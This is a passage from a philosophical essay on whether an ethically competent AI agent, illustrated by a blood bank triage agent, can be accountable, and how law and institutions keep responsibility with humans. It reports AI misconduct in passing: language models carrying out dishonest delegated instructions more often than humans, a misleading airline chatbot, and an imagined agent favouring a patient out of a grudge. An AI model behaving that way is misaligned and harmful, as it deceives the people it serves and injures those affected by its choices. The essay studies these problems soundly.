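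Fischer and Ravizza also require the process behind a decision to be the agent's own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it, which includes coming to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame. A system trained to believe that only humans are accountable might respond to reasons as well as any person does and still never meet this condition. That would support separating decision from accountability, but the support seems suspect, because parents could not put their daughter beyond blame by teaching her that nothing was ever her fault.

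### Companies and game-playing agents

List's own argument starts from companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible might have avoided this shortfall. A well-organised company can judge what is permissible, for example through an ethics committee, and act on its judgment. People can also challenge its actions and get reasons in reply.

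List describes such a company as an AI system whose hardware is social, and he sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware could not meet the same conditions. In 2021 he thought existing AI systems fell well short of them. He doesn't argue that machines must be responsible because people need someone to blame.

The analogy is weakest for sanctions. A court can take money from a company, and its shareholders and managers will mind the loss. The blood bank agent owns nothing and, as far as anyone knows, would not mind a sanction. List's three conditions do not require an agent to be able to undergo a sanction or repair a harm, and he suggests supplying the money separately, through assets, guarantees or insurance. So even if the agent met his conditions, it might be answerable without being accountable in Watson's sense. A defender of separation can therefore accept premise 2 and reject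 premise 1.

In 2025, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, drew on Dennett and List to argue that agents built on language models have "functional free will". He considered Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. In a passage that The Debrief quotes, he argues that the only viable way to explain their behavior is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. In *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Aalto University's statement about the study, he adds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. The statement also raises the possibility that responsibility will move from the developer to the agent.

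Voyager can have goals, alternatives and intentions while it digs for diamonds without having obligations to anyone, so functional free will alone implies little about moral obligation. If Martela is right, agents that people already use meet something like List's condition of control. The remaining dispute is whether they can make moral judgments, which is the ability that developers of an ethically competent system are trying to build.

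### Engineered values and upbringing

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, reject premise 1 for another reason. They argue that even a robot with all the capacities that moral agency requires would not be responsible, because of how it acquired them. This argument avoids a weakness they had noticed in other sceptics' arguments in an earlier paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). When a philosopher names a capacity that robots lack, an engineer can promise to build it into the next generation, but no engineer can give a robot a history in which nobody engineered it.

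They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but, after years of careful reflection, values many things above philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now loves her work and, like Ann, endorses her values when she reflects on them. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If he is right, autonomy must depend partly on how a person came to hold their values, since the two women's minds are now alike in every relevant respect.

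In Mele's terms, Beth's new values are compelled, because she cannot get rid of them and did not arrange this herself. Hakli and Mäkelä apply the idea to robots. A robot needs some objective before it will do anything, even learn, and they argue that the objective its designers give it is compelled in Mele's sense. What the robot learns later doesn't change this, because the objective guides the learning.

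Parents also instil values in children who cannot refuse them. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that only some kinds of external influence undermine autonomy. They imagine a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years he grows uneasy, rethinks his life and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could give up its values like this.

People cannot shed all their values either. A loving mother cannot decide to stop caring about her children. If her parents had made her incapable of cruelty, most people would still credit her for her kindness. Hakli and Mäkelä also accept that a value can be compelled even if no one instilled it on purpose, which makes it hard to exempt the values humans got from evolution.

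*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) describes two kinds of reply to manipulation arguments. Soft-line replies stress the difference between manipulation by another agent and impersonal causes. Hard-line replies stress the similarity, and accept that manipulated agents can be free and responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä have said that compulsion does not need a manipulator, so they cannot rely on the presence of one. They have to rely instead on the difference between values that an agent can shed and values that it cannot.

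That difference depends on the system. A robot that learns by maximising a fixed reward cannot question the reward. Training leaves a language model with dispositions, and the model need not be maximising any reward while it runs the blood bank. It can criticise its own priorities in writing and act differently for the rest of the night, though it usually cannot retrain itself. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument would not apply to a future system that could revise its values over years, as the soldier's son did. But a blood bank would have good reason to avoid an agent whose reasoning might lead it to stop caring about patients.

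Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is uncertain, but it suits a defender of separation better than Véliz's does. They are willing to suppose that a robot has every capacity needed to make moral decisions well. They deny that it would be a moral agent, but the defender is already willing to concede that.

### Why better systems make separation harder to defend

Training that makes an AI system more competent also weakens any exemption from blame that rests on its lack of understanding. At an inquiry, the director would want to justify leaving the agent in charge overnight by showing that it understood what was at stake for the two patients. But she would be tempted to argue that it didn't understand in order to exempt it from blame. She can avoid contradicting herself by giving a reason for the exemption that does not depend on incompetence, such as that the agent cannot be punished or that other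 people fixed its values.

List would add legal pressure by having regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility or their human legal representatives take on full responsibility for them. The first option would encourage developers to build accountable machines, while separation relies on the second. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer responsibility can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. If so, a hospital could agree by contract to pay for the agent's mistakes, but the contract alone would not make it morally responsible for them.

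In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) separates competence from accountability. He thinks a trustworthy agent must act intentionally and take account of the norms that govern its behaviour, but he treats who can be held accountable as a separate, institutional question. This would allow institutions to keep legal accountability, though not necessarily moral accountability, with humans however good the agents became.

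### Whether sharing responsibility would reduce what humans owe

The agent and the humans around it might share responsibility. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats responsibility as a role that human and artificial agents can divide between them within a system of people and technology. Hakli and Mäkelä disagree. They argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either, even when they work so closely with people that some philosophers would call the combination a single hybrid agent.

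If the agent could bear a share of accountability, the effect on the humans would depend on whether they were sharing compensation or blame. Compensation is a fixed sum, so whatever one party pays reduces what the others owe. Assigning part of the debt to an agent with no assets would leave the patient's family with less than they are owed. Blame does not have to be divided this way. Two people who rob a bank together can each be fully to blame, and a third robber would not make them less guilty. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, similarly argues that a group can bear responsibility over and above its members. The director who left only one doctor on call must answer to the family just as fully for that decision, whether or not the agent is also accountable.

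Responsibility for the choice between the two patients is harder to divide. List compares a system's designers to parents, who shape a child but are not normally responsible for what their adult child does. He still holds people responsible for their part in operating, authorising or designing a system. Similarly, a hospital that appoints a competent doctor is accountable for appointing and supervising her, while she is accountable for her own decisions. If the agent ever became accountable as the doctor is, the director could divide responsibility with it in the same way, and would be less accountable to the family for the choice itself. Under separation, the director or another human must also answer for that choice, although no human made it.

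## Whether humans can answer for what they did not decide

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it would often be unjust to hold people responsible for what a learning machine does. Most of his examples were ordinary machines, such as a lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor, but the argument also applies to machines that make moral choices.

### The responsibility gap argument

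Matthias starts with how people assign responsibility for machines that do not learn. An operating manual describes what the machine will do in normal use. This gives the operator control, and she accepts responsibility by switching the machine on. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

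No manual can describe in advance how a learning machine will behave. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records how hard each kind of terrain was to cross and uses those records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars.

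Matthias was concerned with the humans and did not consider whether the machine itself might be responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, ruled that out for the foreseeable future. Together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and knew enough about it.
2. When a learning system makes a choice, no human has enough control over that choice or enough knowledge of it.
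3. The system cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for harm that results from the choice.

A responsibility gap exists only if somebody ought to answer for the harm. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely steered rover in a Martian sandstorm, nobody is responsible, and Matthias thinks society can bear the loss.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. He thinks their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they could not control its later choices, just as parents cannot control a grown child's. The commanding officer did not choose the target. The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares such weapons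 to child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to control and too young to be responsible. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

The blood bank's director meets two of the three usual conditions for responsibility. She freely chose to run the agent overnight, and her choice helped cause what followed. She fails the third condition, knowledge, because she did not know that two patients would need the same units or which of them the agent would favor. She therefore had no control over the agent's choice, although she contributed to it.

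Premise 2 depends heavily on the word "enough". Matthias considers the reply that people can know a learning machine statistically, for instance that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance. He rejects it because a statistic does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But people often answer for risks that they know only as probabilities, as a driver does when she speeds through a village with no idea whom she might hit. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning.

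Sparrow also assumes, too hastily, that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. A woman who hires an assassin is responsible for the murder, even though the assassin freely chose to commit it. Unlike the director, however, she intended the death.

### Whether competence widens the gap

The better the agent's judgment, the less reason the director has to watch it. Matthias discusses a program that detects lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check every diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, because it is needed only where no expert is available. Sparrow similarly expected armies to stop requiring human approval, because approval takes time and enemies can attack the communication link.

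People may also defer to a system because of its reputation. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not challenge the Vincennes because they thought its sophisticated Aegis defense system gave its crew information they lacked.

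*Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) argues that people who work with a reliable system gradually stop seeing its results as their own. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) argues that the most pressing ethical risk of military AI is that commanders will use it as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgment. Both describe people who neglect a responsibility they still have. If the director stopped reading the agent's logs out of complacency, an inquiry could blame her for that.

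The gap widens when her trust in the agent is justified. Suppose the agent has decided well for three years and she checks one release in fifty. If an unchecked release then kills someone, she may not have been negligent. A more competent agent would cause fewer deaths, but it would be harder to find anyone to blame for the rest.

Competence can also narrow the gap. The director could give the agent two hundred imaginary cases before its first night and read how it would decide each one. If the agent decides real cases the same way, she would then know much more about its judgment than the owner of Matthias's lift knows about the lift.

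### Tracing the harm to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may have no control over his car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven used this idea in their account of "meaningful human control". They argue that a system can be under human control even when nobody is supervising it, if it meets two conditions. The first is tracking, which means that the system's behavior responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it. The second is tracing, which means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

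Tracking can fail even when a system gives good results. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A blood bank agent that favored whichever hospital wrote the longest message might similarly do well for months without tracking anything the director cared about.

These conditions would help the director answer for the agent, but a hospital may not meet them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so the gap remains. Tracing also fails if the earlier choice was innocent. Khomkhunsorn gives the example of a driver who kills a pedestrian after someone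 secretly drugged his drink.

In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) would limit computers to decisions that are easy to trace. She distinguishes original decisions, such as writing the rules of a sport, from derivative ones, such as refereeing a match. In her main example, a nurse follows hospital guidelines and gives a young woman with chest pain low priority, and the woman has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse.

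The agent's decision would be mostly derivative if the director had written a rule for releasing reserved units to a patient who would otherwise die. But the case for an ethically competent agent rests on situations that no rule settles. Alrawashdeh would not let computers make those decisions, no matter how well they did so, because a victim needs someone she can say "you have wronged me" to.

### Commanders and delegates

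Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that a commander does control something, though it is less specific than a particular bombing. On his definition, she controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if she gave the order and would not occur if she didn't. If she sends an autonomous aircraft on patrol, she does not control whether it bombs a particular column, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another target. But she does control whether anyone is exposed to the risk of being bombed. Himmelreich compares her to the leader of a mountain rescue team who orders a dangerous rescue in which the climber and a ranger die. The leader may have done nothing blameworthy, but she still has to answer for taking the risk.

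This makes the director answerable for letting an agent choose between patients. It doesn't make her responsible for the agent's choice of one patient over another, and Himmelreich accepts the equivalent conclusion about the bombing. The comparison with human soldiers is weaker still because a commander's responsibility for what her soldiers do normally adds to their own. Under separation the agent has none, so the director's responsibility would have to cover everything.

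Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that harm caused by an autonomous system is attributable to the people who delegated the task to it, even if they later lost control of the system and could not foresee what it would do. These people include those who deployed the system and those who designed, constrained and approved it.

One of Porter's examples is a lifting robot in a care home. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Porter would attribute the injury both to the people who deployed the robot and to those who developed and approved it. Whether they are also to blame depends on the decision to delegate. They are to blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment, or if the robot's purpose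 did not justify the risk.

Porter treats delegation as an exception to the usual rule that responsibility requires control and knowledge. Defenders of the gap argument will ask what justifies the exception, apart from the wish to find someone responsible. Attributability in Watson's sense also requires an act to express a person's own values, and the agent's choice between two patients may express none of the director's.

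Human delegates sometimes share responsibility with the people they act for. Porter thinks AI systems could do so only if they were moral agents, which she says current systems are not. If a future system learned to act out of genuine regard for others, she would assign it a minimal share of responsibility. Successful moral training might therefore undermine her exclusion of machines.

### Accepting responsibility without fault

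Perhaps the director could volunteer to take responsibility for what the AI system does. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a commander could agree in advance to take the blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon did under her command. Maximilian Kiener rejected this in 2022 and suggested people could instead make themselves answerable, much as they can give permission by saying so. Kiener (2025) combines this power with "strict moral answerability", under which a person may have to answer for a harm that was not her fault.

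Kiener's proposal is more plausible than the one he rejects. A father can offer to take the blame for his adult son's theft, but the offer does not make him guilty. He can still agree to meet the victim and answer questions. The proposal's weakness is that nobody has to volunteer. If the director declines, the family may be left with no one to answer them. If her employer pressures a junior doctor to accept instead, the family will get someone who knows little about the agent.

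Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, would assign responsibility whether or not anyone volunteers for it. He considers harms that arise when many agents, some human and some artificial, each do something morally neutral in itself. By default, he would hold every agent in the network that caused the harm fully responsible, whatever it intended, unless it could show that it was not involved. This is a marked change from his 2004 paper with Sanders, in which they welcomed an end to the search for a responsible individual.

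The method imitates the training of a neural network, in which engineers pass the error in an output back through the layers and adjust the connections. Society would likewise identify a harm, hold everyone in the network responsible, and repeat this until the results were acceptable.

Floridi illustrates his proposal with two Dutch cases. Dutch law let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. When a third joined them, the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that each of the three was fully responsible, because any of them could easily have put things right. In 1931 the same court had considered a case in which a fourth boat was moored in a row legally limited to three. It held only the fourth boat responsible, because the others could not easily have moved. At the blood bank, the director could change the rota and the developers could retrain the agent, but the hospital that sent an honest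 request could do much less.

Floridi admits that his scheme will sometimes be unfair and may make people too cautious. He replies that people would know the rule in advance, and that incentives could encourage reasonable risks. But two problems remain for a defender of separation. Floridi intends this kind of responsibility to prevent harm rather than assign blame, so it might make the blood bank safer without giving the family anyone to resent. He also extends it to artificial agents that can learn from their interactions, so the blood bank agent would be responsible alongside the humans.

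### Whether some gaps are welcome

John Danaher used the term "retribution gap" in 2016 for cases in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. In 2022 he argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option involves a serious moral loss, the person who chooses bears a heavy burden, and delegating the choice to a machine could spare her. The duty doctor might be glad never again to decide which of two patients gets the last four units.

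But her relief would deprive the family of the person they could have questioned. Hospitals would also be tempted to describe careless decisions as tragic ones. And Danaher's argument cannot support separation, because he accepts that sometimes no human will be accountable.

There may also be fewer gaps than this debate suggests. Khomkhunsorn points out that some harms are blameless because nobody intended them, nobody was negligent or reckless, and they were beyond anyone's control. Such harms leave no gap in blame to fill. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the real difficulty with AI is an abundance of responsibility. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, Matthias described the problem partly in terms of power, saying that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

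### Blame, explanation and repair

Much of the disagreement comes from treating blame, explanation and repair as a single burden. People deserve blame only when they are themselves at fault. The director can deserve blame for deploying an untested agent or for leaving only one doctor on call, but not for a choice she neither made nor could have foreseen, even if she agrees to accept the blame.

An explanation has to cover both why the agent released the units and why people let it decide. The director can justify letting it decide by giving her own reasons. To explain the release, she can only report what the log and whatever tests the engineers run show, and the log may not show what produced the decision. She can still say whether she thinks the decision was right, much as a new head teacher does when answering for a decision her predecessor made.

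Repair is the easiest of the three for someone who did not decide. Parents pay for a window their child broke and apologise to the neighbor. The director can arrange compensation, apologise on behalf of the blood bank, and change how it works at night.

Humans can therefore explain and repair the effects of every decision the agent makes, but they can deserve blame for only some of those decisions. The third claim of separation is defensible if being accountable means that others can rightly demand at least one of explanation, repair or blame. It is false if accountability requires somebody to deserve blame whenever the agent does something that would be blameworthy in a person.

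### Two nights at the blood bank

Suppose that a month before the agent started work, testers found that it gave too much weight to the word "urgent". It ranked a stable patient above a bleeding one when only the stable patient's hospital had used the word. The director read the testers' report and started the agent on schedule. One night the agent sends the four reserved units to a stable patient whose hospital has marked the request as urgent. The surgical patient deteriorates before morning and dies for lack of blood.

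The director knew that the agent made this kind of mistake, though she did not know that this patient would die. She deserves blame for running it anyway, and the developers deserve blame if they released it without a fix or a clear warning. Her decision satisfies even the demanding version of premise 1, since she knew about such errors and had the power to prevent them. She also owes the family an account of why she accepted the risk, and the blood bank owes them repair. All of this holds even if the agent was ethically competent in other respects.

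On another night, the testing has gone well and the director has two doctors on call, but a phone network failure has cut both off. A patient is bleeding to death. The surgeons have confirmed that their operation can wait, and a van with fresh supplies is due at six. The agent releases the units. At four the surgical patient suddenly begins to bleed and dies before the van arrives.

An experienced night manager would probably have made the same choice, and nobody would have blamed her. So letting a machine decide has not helped anyone escape deserved blame. The family can still ask why the other patient came first. The director can show them what the agent knew at the time, tell them whether she agrees with its decision, and explain why she trusted it to decide. The family may be disappointed that nobody can say "I chose, and these were my reasons". The blood bank can apologise for the death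 and support the family without admitting fault.

The hardest case for separation lies between these two. Suppose the agent passed every sensible test, then sent the units to the wrong patient because the patient who should have received them had once complained about the hospital. A human manager who chose for that reason would deserve blame, but the agent is exempt and the director could not have foreseen the choice. The family would get an explanation and compensation, but nobody would deserve blame for the choice itself.

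The director could not use the same excuse for long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm and was surprised by how fast it copied itself. His surprise may have been a fair excuse when worms were new, but nobody would accept it now. After the inquiry, the director would know that the agent could hold a complaint against a patient, and she would be to blame if she put it back into use without finding out why.

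## How accountability is kept with people in practice

Lawmakers, courts and diplomats mostly assume that people can be held accountable for whatever an AI system does. Their rules stop a defendant from shifting blame to the system, but often don't specify which person is accountable.

### Rules that stop people from blaming the machine

In 2019 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for a responsible chain of human command. The principles are not legally binding and do not specify who in the chain is accountable, so the relatives of the bombed soldiers in Sparrow's example could cite them against the programmers, the commanding officer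 or the minister who bought the aircraft.

The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after thirteen years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

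Civilian cases usually reach the law as claims for money. A well-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Under the policy on another page of the site, they could not claim it after the trip. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt still had to bring a claim to get the money.

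Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

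Rivers found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not merely because it owned the chatbot. This reasoning suits a factual error that somebody could have checked against the airline's policy, but it is less useful for a choice between two patients, where there may be no correct answer to check against. Small claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts.

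Still, the way Rivers handled missing evidence could help the blood bank patient's family. Air Canada was best placed to show what the bereavement fare would have been, but offered no evidence. Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure. A court could draw a similar inference against a blood bank that failed to produce its agent's log.

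California has a similar law. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)*, lists the state's labor federation among its supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

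The California law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which traces its logic to a 1979 IBM statement that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. California accepts that computers can't be held accountable but still lets them make decisions, and the people who built or used them will answer for those decisions. This is close to a legal separation of decision making from accountability.

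But the ban is narrow, because defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In the case of the agent that sent blood to the wrong patient because the right one had once complained about the hospital, the director could not tell a Californian court that the agent did this by itself. She could say that no reasonable director would have foreseen it, and if the court agreed, a negligence claim against her would probably fail. The statute therefore does not close the responsibility gap, and it leaves her and the developers free to blame each other.

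The SAFE AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, might close more of this gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that liability did not depend on fault, the family could claim from the developers even though nobody had foreseen the agent's grudge. As of 4 December 2026, the Act was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes another draft, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

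There is a good reason to hold developers accountable, since they can correct a fault for every customer at once. But the director decided to have only one doctor on call, and she would have less reason to hire a second doctor if the developers were held accountable for every bad release.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is instead meant to put a capable person in place before anything goes wrong. People overseeing a system that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so it might well cover the blood bank agent. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the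 European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind.

The AI Act does not settle who compensates a victim. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with this, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many companies involved in one AI product. A separate directive on defective products fills part of the gap by counting software as a product, so a software manufacturer may have to pay for a defect even if it was not at fault. This directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

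### Blame that lands on the nearest operator

A rule that keeps accountability with humans can still place it on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a human operator can take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

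One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall. Many accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them in an emergency.

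A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how an operator and a company can share blame. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The software's designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut its test crews from two people to one.

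In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber compensated Herzberg's family through a settlement, and Vasquez was the only party convicted of a crime.

Vasquez deserved some blame because she had been looking at her phone, and the Safety Board thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. But the Board also criticised Uber's safety culture, its supervision of its operators and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but none of the people who had designed her job so badly.

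Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so they can't be used to estimate how often operators take the blame for others. But they do show that formally putting a human in charge is not enough, since Uber had a human in the driver's seat. Similarly, a blood bank could require its duty doctor to approve every release by phone. If she approved a bad one at four in the morning after hearing a ten-second summary, she would be blamed even though she had little chance to catch the mistake.

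### Overseers with almost nothing to choose

Software can also reduce an overseer's control by narrowing her options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects her sense of responsibility. They analysed data from 274 people recruited online, who each watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. In every video the drone ran into difficulty, such as bad weather. The video then stopped, six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

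A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. One group could select any of the six actions, and the other groups could select only four, two or one. The last flight crashed regardless of what participants did. Participants then rated how responsible they were, and how responsible the AI and its developer were, on seven-point scales.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who all felt about equally responsible. Those with one option also decided faster and made fewer mistakes, but cutting the options from six to two did not measurably improve accuracy. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. They held the developer similarly responsible in all four groups. Ratings of the AI differed between the groups with one option and six, although the paper's abstract reports no change.

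The experiment measured how responsible people felt in a simulation with nothing at stake, not how responsible they were. For the people with one option, the feeling seems accurate, because they could only approve the AI's choice or do nothing. The result for two options is more troubling, because it suggests that a hospital might be able to make its overseers feel responsible by giving them just one more option. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and say it would be unreasonable to hold an overseer responsible if the AI left her one suitable action and one unsuitable one, but their results suggest that she might feel responsible anyway.

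In this experiment, restricting the options improved performance only when it left no meaningful choice. A hospital that cared only about avoiding mistakes would therefore have a reason to remove the choice that makes it fair to hold its overseer accountable. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require an overseer at all in such cases. If a hospital removes the choice for safety, it would be more honest to hold whoever designed the restriction accountable and to say that the overseer is there to press a button.

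### Setting a goal and looking away

People who do have control may use a machine to avoid facing what they are doing. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants reported the results of die rolls and could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had rolled.

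When participants reported their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. When a machine reported for them and they wrote its rules, such as what to report after rolling a three, about 75% were honest. When they instead set a dial between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16% were honest. Participants using the dial did not have to tell the machine to lie. The effect appeared whether delegating was optional or required.

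In other studies, participants gave written instructions to a human or to a language model. The models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the humans. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old and newer ones may refuse more often, but the finding about people does not depend on the model.

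The stakes in these studies were small, and participants did not have to explain themselves afterwards. A director who expected an inquiry might be more careful. But the studies suggest how she could avoid noticing that she had made a moral choice. Suppose she tells the agent to minimise how much blood expires, and it starts refusing requests from small rural hospitals, which return more unused units. She never ordered anyone to neglect rural patients. A human night manager might have objected to the results, but a compliant agent would carry on.

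AB 316 would stop her from blaming the agent, but she could still argue that the outcome was unforeseeable. A court or inquiry could respond by treating the goal as her decision and asking what a careful person would have expected a capable system to do with it.

### Discretion and the fear of punishment

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that public bodies lose track of accountability because of how they design their systems and institutions, and that they can choose better designs. They warn of "ethics sinks", which are responsibility gaps that go unnoticed because people mistake a machine for a moral agent. Their framework has three requirements:

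1. Public bodies must maintain clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects.
2. The humans involved must be able to verify that a system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
3. Public bodies should use AI only where it does not undermine their ability to carry out legislation faithfully and to provide long-term stability.

The first requirement applies on the condition that whoever is accountable has both discretion and an aversion to punishment. The people in Elish's moral crumple zones are averse to punishment but lack discretion. AI systems don't meet the condition either, because even if one responded to penalties, its operators could remove that response whenever they liked.

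Traditional bureaucracies keep discretion and blame roughly in proportion. Civil servants give up much of their freedom to decide, and in exchange they carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. AI can upset this arrangement because, as Schmitz and Bryson note, it tends to move discretion to the software's designers. If the blame stays with the front-line official, she is held responsible for decisions she had little freedom to make, and the designers may exercise discretion with little risk of blame.

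Verification is harder for moral decisions than the framework suggests. In Schmitz and Bryson's example, software highlights where two documents disagree, and an official can check the result against the documents without knowing how the software works. The director could likewise check whether the agent read the stock level correctly. But competent doctors may disagree about which patient should have received the blood, so she can probably verify only that a reasonable doctor could defend the agent's choice.

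Schmitz and Bryson do not endorse separation. They compare AI to muscles and ligaments, in that it makes an organisation more capable without setting its goals or deciding between contested policies. An agent that applied the blood bank's policy to a difficult case might fit this description, but one that decided for itself whether urgency should count for more than a reservation would not.

They also value the variety of moral outlooks among human officials, who correct one another. If every blood bank in a country ran the same agent, a single bad disposition could affect patients everywhere at once. Each local director would have to answer for an error that neither she nor her colleagues elsewhere were in a position to notice.

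### What an accountable person needs

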